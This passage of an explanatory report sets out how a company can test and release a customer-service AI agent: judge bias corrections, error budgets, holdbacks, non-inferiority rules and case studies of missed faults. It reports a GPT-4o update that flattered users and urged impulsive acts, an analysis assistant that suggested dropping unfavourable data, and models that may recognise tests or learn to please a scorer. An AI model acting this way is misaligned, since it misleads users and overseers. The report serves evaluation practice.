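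Li traces much of this to one rule. The written policy says an agent should not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did so about seven times per successful retail conversation, while GPT-4o rarely did. The database check does not test for this rule, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited it in 32% of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. The judge was arguably right about the policy, so the two scores measured different things. The refund company has to decide before the trial whether breaking such a rule counts as a failure.

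Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. A majority vote of the three judges on the coding tasks still left version-dependent errors in 11 of 20 comparisons. Hiding the agent's closing message, which might persuade the judges, made no measurable difference. When Li showed the judges the same code with and without the message, their average acceptance rate for faulty code changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points.

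Correcting the candidate's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The refund example shows why. The usual correction subtracts the rate of wrong acceptance from the score and divides by the gap between the rates of right and wrong acceptance. For the control, this gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 80%, which is correct. For the candidate, it gives (0.79 − 0.30)/0.60 = 81.7% instead of 78%, because the 30% rate of wrong acceptance no longer applies. Dividing by a smaller gap magnifies every error more, and the typical gap for Li's coding judges was only between 0.19 and 0.38, compared with 0.60 in the example.

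Automated tests can also be wrong. Another model reviewed a sample of code that had failed the tests but satisfied most of the judges, and it disputed the tests' verdict in 23% of cases. No human had yet reviewed the code. Errors in the tests could change the size of the effects, although Li found no sign that the disputed cases were concentrated among the stronger agents.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

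Old error rates don't carry over, so the company has to check the judge on the current versions. Lonkar gives a way to do this when both versions can answer the same cases, as in an offline test. A trusted procedure, such as blinded human scoring, defines the correct result, but the company applies it only to a separate set of calibration cases.

All scores lie between 0 and 1. Let G be the candidate's average gain over the comparison version as measured by the judge, and let T be the same gain as measured by the trusted procedure. The judge's bias is b = G − T, so T = G − b. The company can only estimate G and b from samples, so it looks for a value that T is very unlikely to fall below.

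The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent values is far from its expected value. If the values lie in a range of width w, the chance that an average of n of them exceeds its expected value by u or more is at most exp(−2nu²/w²). The same limit applies to the chance that the average falls below its expected value by u or more.

1. On n evaluation cases, the judge scores both versions, and the average gain is g. Each gain lies between −1 and 1, so w = 2. If the company accepts an error probability e, then, except with that probability, G is at least g − √(2 ln(1/e)/n).
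2. On m calibration cases, the judge and the trusted procedure both score the two versions, and the average difference between their measured gains is a. Each difference lies between −2 and 2, so w = 4. Except with probability c, the bias b is at most a + √(8 ln(1/c)/m).
3. Subtracting the largest plausible bias from the smallest plausible gain gives the lower bound

T ≥ g − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − a − √(8 ln(1/c)/m),

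which fails with probability at most e + c.

Suppose there are 20,000 cases of each kind, and e and c are both 0.025. The judge measures a gain of 12 points, and the bias estimated from the calibration cases is 3 points. The lower bound is 12 − 1.9 − 3 − 3.8 = 3.3 points, with each term rounded. The best estimate of the true gain is 9 points, but the company can be 95% confident only that it is more than about 3.

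Lonkar tested the correction in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The rule accepted a candidate only if its lower bound was at least 0.05. When the judge overrated every candidate by 0.25, harmful candidates appeared to gain 0.15. The uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, and the corrected rule accepted none. About three campaigns would be expected to contain no harmful candidates, so the uncorrected rule failed in nearly every campaign that had one.

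The correction matters less when the bias is smaller. With a bias of 0.10, harmful candidates appeared to make no difference, and even the uncorrected rule accepted none of them. The correction also needs a lot of data. With a bias of 0.25 and 5,000 cases of each kind, the corrected rule accepted only 66% of the good candidates, although their true gain was five times the threshold. It accepted all of them with 20,000 cases of each kind.

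The correction also fails if the calibration cases are unlike the test cases. Lonkar simulated a judge with a bias of 0.25 in the test but only 0.05 on the calibration cases, and the corrected rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 cases of each kind. A company could make this mistake by calibrating its judge on a few clear-cut refunds. Lonkar did not test the method on a real agent, so these results only show how the arithmetic behaves under chosen conditions.

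The formula doesn't apply directly to the live refund trial, where each customer reaches only one version. The company can instead draw cases at random from each arm, have blinded staff score them, and compare the judge's errors in the two arms. To estimate the difference in bias as precisely as stage 2 estimates the difference in success, staff would have to score about 9,400 of the 10,000 cases in each arm if they disagree with the judge on 15% of cases, or about 1,250 per arm if they disagree on 2%.

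Li reached a similar conclusion using a different method. With trusted results for 80 problems, adding a judge's verdicts on all the other problems narrowed the confidence interval by only about 5%. The refund company should therefore use ordinary code to score whatever it can from payment records, and use the model only for questions the records can't answer. Human scores aren't perfect either. On a set of web tasks Li also analysed, two experts agreed on 89% of the cases both had scored, so the company should have two people score some of the same cases and report how often they agree.

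### Fixed code for the numbers

Companies increasingly use AI assistants to analyse their experiments, which adds another source of error. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Meta. Its language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but does no calculations. Ordinary code produces every reported number, because it gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data, while a model may give a different answer or invent one.

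Early on, the assistant wrote its own code to fetch data, which was slow and often failed. Meta now mostly gives it commands with fixed inputs, which reject requests for dates outside the experiment before producing any number. For formal reports, a template checks that every section is complete and that every table comes from a recorded calculation. When Meta used the assistant to answer questions on a forum, where no template applied, the quality of its answers dropped noticeably, although Daley and colleagues don't say by how much.

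A score can be calculated correctly from misleadingly chosen data. In some sessions, the assistant suggested leaving out days with unfavourable results. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant difference, or a valid reason for removing a particular date, and occasionally they succeeded. This is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. P-hacking used to take an analyst hours, but an assistant can try another version in seconds.

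The refund company should write the analysis script before the trial, test it on the A/A data, and record its hash with the manifests. The assistant can then run the script and explain the output, but it must not be able to edit the script or choose the dates. It can still search freely for the cause of a fault. At Meta, the assistant took ten minutes to find that a measure counted some events twice. Daley and colleagues say the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. If such a search turns up an apparent improvement, the company should treat it as an idea for the next trial. Meta also audits past sessions for searches across dates or measures and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. The refund company can audit its own assistant's logs in the same way.

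## What can a small, short trial fail to detect?

A company can assign customers fairly, score both arms correctly and still release a harmful candidate. The company may not have measured the harm, or the harm may have been too rare, too slow to develop or too dependent on full traffic to appear among a few thousand people in three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of releases in which small-scale testing missed a serious fault.

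### A fault that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a candidate had to go through:

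- Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Expert staff talked to the model at length to judge how it felt to use.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

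Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that a handful of versions reached the A/B test. One, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say OpenAI launched HH because it had good numbers, and OpenAI later called the decision wrong.

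More users would not have helped, because none of these measures penalised sycophancy, and some probably favoured it. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of click as one of its measures. Suppose the refund company scores its agents by customer satisfaction, and a flattering candidate raises the share of satisfied customers from 80% to 82%. With 10,000 customers in each arm, the gain is 3.5 standard errors. With 40,000, it is seven, so the larger trial would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the candidate is better.

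Users did complain as soon as everyone had the update, which may be a reason to run a larger test. They also described in their own words what the model did and posted examples, which a thumbs-up count can't capture. A small trial can collect the same kind of evidence if somebody reads the conversations. If a fault affects 3% of conversations, someone who reads 100 random ones has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Before stage 2 and again before release, experienced staff at the refund company should read 100 conversations from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, and write down whatever seems wrong.

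These readers also need the power to block a release. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and possibly add an early phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

An expert's unease is weak evidence on its own. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. When unease blocks a candidate, the company should therefore use the pause to turn the impression into a test. If a reviewer thinks the refund candidate agrees too readily, staff can write 50 requests in which the customer is plainly mistaken and count how often each version gives in. OpenAI could have done something similar, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy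 in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

An A/B test can measure sycophancy if someone decides to count it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users, and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the comparison is most convincing if the test used a different scorer. Otherwise, GPT-5 might have learned to be sycophantic in ways the scorer misses, much as GPT-4o had learned to please the users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

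Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A frozen control can have the same defect as the candidate, and the trial will then show no difference between them. This would happen if both refund agents wrongly refused customers who write poor English. The company should therefore set a minimum standard for its most serious measures, which the candidate has to meet even if the control doesn't.

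### Faults that grow with traffic

The faults at Anthropic began in the software and hardware settings around its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first to 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

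Suppose a similar fault cuts the refund agent's success rate from 80% to 40% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, far less than the 1.6 points that stage 2 can reliably detect. If it affects 16%, the overall rate falls by 6.4 points, well above that threshold. A 21-day trial that started on 5 August would have ended before the increase. If both arms used the faulty router, both rates would fall and the comparison would show no difference, however large the trial.

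Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message, but some were affected much more than others, which an average failure rate doesn't show. If 1,000 customers send 50 messages each and 0.8% go wrong, there are 400 bad messages. Scattered at random, these would reach about 330 customers, most of them only once, but sticky routing could concentrate them on eight customers and spoil every message for those eight. The refund company should therefore also count the customers in each arm who had several failures.

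Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code also exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the hardware, and this bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word from the model's options. It appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together) and depended on which operations had run before, so a test on a server with little traffic could easily miss it.

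Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small canary groups first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Early complaints looked like normal variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic said it would make its quality tests more sensitive and run them continuously on the live service.

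A small trial can miss harms that appear only at high volume, even if the candidate has no bugs. Suppose the incumbent hands off 10% of refund requests to staff and the candidate hands off 14%. In stage 1, the candidate sends the team 80 extra cases a week, but after full release it would send 8,000. Fraudsters also have little reason to study an agent that serves 1% of customers. Before release, the company should estimate how much of each shared resource, such as staff time and calls to the model provider, the candidate would use at full traffic, and check that there is enough capacity. It should then expand the release in steps, with the incumbent ready to take over, and plot routing and server changes on the same chart as the success rate so that engineers can see which change came just before a fall.

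Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another series of complaints to three changes that affected different users at different times. As in 2025, the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation at first, and neither tests nor use by staff initially reproduced the problems.

One change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff did not catch the bug. A short test session doesn't include the hour-long pause that triggers it, and a separate change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. A refund trial should therefore include customers who return after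 a long gap. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

Another change told the agent to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Its tests had correctly measured a slight loss of quality from that change, but it wrongly assumed that users would accept the loss. For future changes that might reduce quality, Anthropic promised broader tests, a waiting period before wider release and gradual rollouts.

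### Harms too rare to appear

Stage 1 may end without a single serious incident. If a harm strikes each customer independently with probability π, the chance that n customers all escape it is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with no incidents, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution:

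π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a trial of 2,000 customers, this is 0.15%, or 300 of the company's 200,000. Medical researchers get almost the same answer with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of people observed.

| Cases with no incident | Highest compatible rate | Affected among 200,000 | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (stage 1) | 0.15% | 300 | 18% |
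| 10,000 (stage 2) | 0.03% | 60 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 95% |

These figures assume that the company notices every incident. When a trial records no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the refund company notices only a third of incidents, the limit for stage 1 triples to 0.45%, or 900 customers. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If 100 of the 2,000 customers are very old and none of them has an incident, the rate in that group could still be 3%.

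Even when a rare harm appears, counting incidents is a poor way to find its cause. If the arms are equal in size, an incident unrelated to the version will fall in the candidate's arm half the time. Five incidents in that arm and none in the other would be fairly good evidence against the candidate, because five unrelated incidents would all fall there only 3% of the time. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 50,000 customers per arm to expect five. It should instead investigate each incident by replaying the request 100 times through each version in a sandbox. If the candidate leaks an address in 30 of those runs and the control in none, the company can attribute the leak to the candidate after a single live incident.

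OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, an estimated 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and an estimated 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At those rates, a trial with 10,000 users per arm would include about seven users from the first group and 15 from the second in each arm. They would also be hard to identify, because a detector that is right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 100 other users while looking for the seven.

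OpenAI therefore adds targeted tests of difficult cases. By its automated scoring, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the previous version. A week-long live trial would need about 1.4 million people to include 1,000 users with such symptoms. OpenAI acknowledges that error rates on deliberately hard cases don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem. The refund company can write its own tests, with forged receipts, customers in distress and requests for someone else's data.

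Average user preferences cannot replace such tests. One ChatGPT feature helps it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI saw no meaningful user preference between answers with and without this feature, so a company that kept only the features its users preferred would drop it.

Replaying old requests can cover more cases than a live trial without exposing anyone to the new system. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took about 1.3 million past conversations, replaced the old model's answer with one from a new model, and estimated how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about 10. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For agents, a second model imitated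 the tools so that no replayed action took effect. Realistic cases also help because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all cases in some traditional tests.

For harms that are rarer still, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolation. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses the highest estimates to predict how the risk grows as queries rise into the billions. The test queries can come from past use or a small beta test, so a limited trial can supply the data even if the harm never occurs. The forecast fails if later users ask different things. The paper suggests updating it with live evidence and searching directly for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

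Monitoring has to continue after release because testing will miss some harms. The company should investigate complaints but not use them to calculate how often harm occurs, since many people never complain. Drug regulators likewise advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

### Harms slower than the trial

A three-week trial can't show what happens to people after six months. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users used GPT-4o every day, but that could mean about 100,000 people. Their attachment grew over far longer than any small A/B test lasts, and it made GPT-4o hard to withdraw, though it doesn't prove harm.

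OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

Usage figures can make dependence look like success. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published just over three months after the GPT-4o update, emphasizes whether people got what they came for, but still treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful. Dependent users also return often, so to distinguish dependence from usefulness, a company has to ask the same people about their sleep, friendships and work over several months, in both arms.

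The staff who take over cases from the refund agent can lose skill, but stage 1 won't show this because they still work almost as before. If the candidate later handles every simple refund, new clerks may never learn the policy on easy cases, because they will receive only the hard ones. The company can give staff a small random share of simple requests and test their decisions on the same kind of cases every few months.

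Customers adapt as well. Suppose the candidate pays anyone who sends a photo of damage, and 10 of the 10,000 customers in its arm send a false one during stage 2. If that rate doubles every month as word spreads, 6.4% of all requests will include a false photo after six months. Replaying last year's requests won't reveal this, because nobody had yet learned to send false photos.

Detecting slow changes like these requires a holdback, the small group that Xu and colleagues would keep on the old version after release. Spotify, which offers software for experiments, describes a feature that shows a 3% gain in a two-week test but only 1% after three months, once the novelty has worn off. Datadog says a holdback is usually 1 to 5% of traffic, and Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022) suggests withholding a feature from 1% of users for several months.

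The refund company already has a suitable group in the customers in buckets 9,900 to 9,999. They were in the control from the first day and have never used the candidate, so they can stay with the incumbent for six months. In each round of requests, comparing these 2,000 customers with the other 198,000 would detect a drop in success of about 2.5 points, which is enough to catch a large decline but not a rare harm.

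A holdback keeps 2,000 people on an agent that the company believes is worse, and it requires engineers to keep applying security fixes to the old version. It also can't isolate effects that reach both groups, such as staff becoming less skilled when they take hand-offs from both versions. The company should set an end date and stop early if either group is clearly being harmed.

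## When may the candidate replace the control, and what changes when trials repeat?

When the last outcomes of stage 2 have arrived, the company has several measures for each arm and must turn them into one decision. Lonkar accepts a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

- It shows a worthwhile gain on at least one primary measure, meaning something the change was supposed to improve.
- On every protected measure, it loses no more than the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss the company has agreed to accept.
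- It passes every mandatory check, such as never calling a forbidden tool.

Before the trial, the company chooses the measures, the smallest worthwhile gain δ and the margins ε. It then applies the first two conditions to the lower end L of a confidence interval, not to the measured difference. If higher scores are better, the candidate needs L ≥ δ on one primary measure and L ≥ −ε on every protected one.

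Suppose the primary measure is the success rate and the smallest worthwhile gain is one percentage point. In stage 2, the control succeeds on 80% of requests and the candidate on 82.4%. The interval for the gain runs from 1.3 to 3.5 points, so the candidate meets the first condition.

The share of customers who dispute a charge with their bank is a protected measure, with a margin of half a point. It is 2% in the control's arm and 2.3% in the candidate's, and the interval for the increase runs from −0.1 to 0.7 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the candidate fails the second condition because disputes may have risen by more than half a point. Treating "no significant difference" as a pass would favour small trials, which miss most differences. In stage 1, even a 40% rise in disputes, from 2% to 2.8%, would not be significant.

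The third condition has no margin, and no success rate can make up for a failed check. Lonkar wants ordinary code to enforce such checks wherever possible, and says a trained classifier should never be the only safeguard if a violation would be unacceptable.

The music service Spotify uses a similar rule. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes an experiment meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes must not fall by more than a set margin, crashes must not rise significantly, and the arms must have the planned sizes.

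They also show that the first two conditions need different corrections. If a gain on any one of several primary measures is enough, each test must be stricter, as with the alarms that can stop a trial. Protected measures don't need this correction, because a harmful candidate must pass every test, including the one for the measure it harms. But requiring every test to pass also makes a good candidate more likely to fail. If each of five independent tests passes a good candidate 80% of the time, it passes all five only 33% of the time. The company can keep the overall chance at 80% or more by giving each test 96% power, which takes about 75% more customers.

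### Three outcomes

The interval for the primary measure can lead to any of three outcomes.

| Interval for the gain in success rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.3 to 3.5 points | Accept, if the candidate meets the other conditions |
| 0.4 to 2.6 points | Inconclusive: the gain is real but may be too small |
| −0.6 to 1.6 points | Inconclusive: there may be no gain at all |
| −1.6 to 0.6 points | Reject: any gain is smaller than one point |

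The company also rejects a candidate that fails a mandatory check or clearly exceeds a margin. It keeps the incumbent after a rejection or an inconclusive result, because it knows how the incumbent behaves, and a candidate with an inconclusive result may still be harmful. Replacing the incumbent after an inconclusive result would also let a team get almost anything released by testing it on too few customers.

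With 10,000 customers per arm, a candidate needs a true gain of about 2.6 points to have an 80% chance of passing the first condition. A candidate that is truly 1.5 points better passes only about one time in seven. The duration cap rules out extending the trial, so a promising candidate that fails needs a new trial.

When a change is meant to save money, cost per request is the primary measure and success rate is a protected one. With a two-point margin, a cheaper candidate whose success rate equals the control's passes the test on success about 94% of the time.

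### When a gain may offset a loss

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of this kind at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. The team wants to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in customer service with a smaller model of its own, which it retrains repeatedly on the model's mistakes. Its definition of success resembles Lonkar's rule. The smaller model's quality must be within a set tolerance of GPT-5.4's, and it must cost less and commit serious violations no more often.

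Their offline test for each new version is looser. Every version handles the same 559 simulated cases, which produce two scores. Simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and reached the right outcome. The Bad Case rate is the share in which a separate inspection of the conversation confirmed a fault, including faults of language or service. The combined score is

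S = ½ × [accuracy + (100 − Bad Case rate)],

and a new version passes if its score is at least as high as the deployed version's.

The fifth retrained version, V5, passed even though its accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.10% (six cases). Its Bad Case rate fell from 4.11% to 1.97% (12 cases), so the combined score rose from 95.53 to 96.07. Jiang, Lei and colleagues chose a combined score to allow such trade-offs. A rule against any loss of accuracy would have blocked V5, which had the fewest confirmed faults of the six versions.

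A margin also permits small losses, but it fixes their size beforehand. Under the combined score, the permitted loss depends on what else improves. A successor that eliminated all of V4's 23 Bad Cases could have failed 23 more simulated cases than V4 and still passed. Gross failures still show up in the score. One experimental version handed customers to staff in its first reply, which gave it a Bad Case rate of only 1.88%, but its accuracy was 15.1%, so its combined score was 56.61.

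The test also doesn't account for chance. A new version exactly as good as the old one would pass about half the time, and so would some that are slightly worse. Two further steps therefore matter: an online comparison, in which the new version and GPT-5.4 serve customers at the same time, and approval by a person.

The online results show why offline scores aren't enough. From V0, the first version, to V1, the combined offline score rose from 93.29 to 94.39, but customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 8.0 points below. The two versions served in different weeks and few customers left ratings, so the wider gap may be chance. Still, satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 did not measurably improve along with the offline score.

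V5 scored 1.73 points higher than GPT-5.4 on satisfaction (p = 0.47), which Jiang, Lei and colleagues describe as parity. That p-value implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 6 points better. With a two-point margin, the result would be inconclusive under Lonkar's rule. The satisfaction score also counts only rated conversations that the agent handled, so a version's hand-offs can affect it.

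### Why many candidates produce false winners

If each trial has a 5% chance of accepting a useless candidate, a company that tests 20 useless candidates has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. The share of accepted candidates that are useless also depends on how many candidates are good. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidates are good and each trial has 80% power. On average, the company accepts eight good candidates and 4.5 useless ones, so more than a third of the candidates it accepts are useless.

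Choosing the best of several candidates also exaggerates its gain. If ten candidates are all exactly as good as the control, and each has its own trial with 10,000 customers per arm, the one with the best result will appear about 0.9 points better than the control on average.

Lonkar's remedy is an error budget, a total chance of error α for the whole series of trials. Suppose each candidate faces R tests, and each test relies on two bounds: one for chance in the sample and one for the judge's bias. For candidate number j, Lonkar allows each bound an error probability of

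3α/(π²j²R).

The squares make the total finite however many candidates follow, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Adding up both bounds for all R tests gives

2 × R × 3α/(π²R) × π²/6 = α.

With α = 0.05, the chance of ever accepting a candidate that falls short on the gain or a margin is at most 5%. The first candidate gets 61% of this 5% budget, and the tenth gets 0.6%. If the refund company has one primary and three protected measures, R is 4, and the allowance per bound is 0.0038 for the first candidate and 0.000038 for the tenth.

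Dividing by R is stricter than Schultzberg and colleagues require, because protected measures need no correction for the decision itself. But the division ensures that all the lower bounds the company reports hold simultaneously.

A smaller allowance requires more data. The table shows how much data is needed for R = 4, first in an offline test, using Lonkar's formula, and then in a live trial. The offline figures assume a true effect ten points better than the threshold, while the live figures assume two points and 80% power.

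| Candidate | Allowance per bound | Cases per measure, offline | Customers per arm, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0038 | 89,000 | 9,900 |
| 10th | 0.000038 | 163,000 | 18,400 |
| 100th | 0.00000038 | 237,000 | 26,800 |

The allowance shrinks a hundredfold between the first candidate and the tenth, but the sample size less than doubles. The offline figures are large because the formula assumes the worst possible variation and four-fifths of the cases are used to check the judge. The live figures use the ordinary formula for two separate groups and assume that payment records establish each outcome. Lonkar's guarantee covers only offline tests on fresh cases, but the budget adds up error probabilities, so a company can apply it to any series of valid tests.

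Stage 2, with 10,000 customers per arm, is large enough for the first candidate but not for the tenth. If the company knows it will test exactly ten candidates, it can divide the budget equally among them, and each trial needs about 13,200 customers per arm. The company must never restart the numbering, even after a rejection, a rollback or a change of approach, because a team that starts again at number one gets the largest allowance every time.

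### Reusing an offline test set

Each live trial has new requests, but offline tests usually reuse the same stored cases. If developers see which cases a candidate failed and write the next prompt to fix them, the new prompt may pass those cases without being any better on others. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that ordinary corrections for running many tests don't cover this problem, because they assume nobody used the test data to design the candidate.

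The REUSE method lets a company keep using one test set if whoever proposes the candidates, a person or an AI system, learns only which candidate won each round or that none did. Scores and individual results stay hidden. The test set can then influence the next candidate only through the list of past decisions. The number of possible lists is finite, and REUSE divides the error budget among them.

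If there are K candidates per round and p earlier promotions (accepted candidates), round t has C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with a promotion. The allowance for each candidate in that round is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

With α = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the first candidate's allowance is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. In round 10, after two promotions, there are 36 possible histories and the allowance is about 0.000001.

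The test counts only the cases where the two versions' results differ. Suppose the candidate succeeds on 60 cases that the current version fails, and fails on 30 that the current version handles. If neither version were better, each of these 90 cases would be a coin toss, and the chance of the candidate winning 60 or more would be about 0.001. That is low enough for the candidate to replace the current version in the first round, but in round 10 it would have to win nearly 70 of the 90.

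Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promoted candidate is a real improvement on the kind of cases the test set represents. The proof assumes that the test set was not used in development and that only the decisions are revealed.

They tested the method on a standard machine-learning task, predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the prediction software in each of 200 rounds. The table gives the totals for 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples. A promotion counts as false if it did not improve results on 50,000 other examples.

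| Rule for promotion | False promotions | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in each round | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 4 of about 190 | 6.45 points |
| Equal share of the budget for every possible test | 0 of about 40 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 of about 95 | 7.02 points |

REUSE probably did better than the equal split because its allowance is much larger in early rounds, when big improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 examples, the equal split nearly caught up, with 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19.

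Promoting the top-scoring candidate in each round reached the same final gain as REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting harm on this task. But the experiment used only one measure, and Sun and colleagues leave secondary measures such as safety and cost to future work. At the refund company, a useless release could increase bank disputes or expose customers to new faults.

The company could use REUSE to decide which candidates to test in a live trial. Developers would get only a yes or a no from the locked test set and would debug on separate cases. Showing them even one failed case from the locked set would void the guarantee.

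### How small losses add up

An accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, and a frozen copy of it serves as the control in the next trial. This allows a gradual decline that no single trial detects. Suppose the agents' success rate on requests in poor English is a protected measure that starts at 90%, with a margin of two points. Ten releases in a row could each lose two points against their predecessor while improving something else. Each would pass, and the rate would fall to 70%.

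Lonkar prevents this by comparing protected measures with a fixed reference, an older version that isn't replaced after each release. Gains on primary measures are still measured against the incumbent. As long as the reference stays the same, every accepted version is within two points of it, however many releases there have been.

From the second trial onward, the company therefore needs a third arm for the reference. The 2,000 customers who stay on the old version after a release are too few to serve as that arm. If they were compared with 10,000 customers using the candidate on a measure near 80%, a candidate equal to the reference would meet a two-point margin only about half the time.

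The reference also goes out of date eventually. Lonkar calls the direct comparison required before a replacement a bridge test, and gives it its own margin and its own number in the error budget. Let Q(A) be the score of the current version A on a protected measure, and let A₀, A₁, …, A_K be the successive references. Then

Q(A) − Q(A₀) = [Q(A) − Q(A_K)] + [Q(A_K) − Q(A_(K−1))] + … + [Q(A₁) − Q(A₀)].

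The intermediate scores cancel, so the equation always holds. If ε is the margin for candidates and ρ₁ to ρ_K are the margins for the replacements, the first bracket is at least −ε and the others are at least −ρ_K to −ρ₁. The total loss is therefore at most

ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K.

With a two-point margin and five replacements at one point each, the limit is 2 + 5 = 7 points. The success rate on requests in poor English can't fall below 83%, no matter how many releases there have been.

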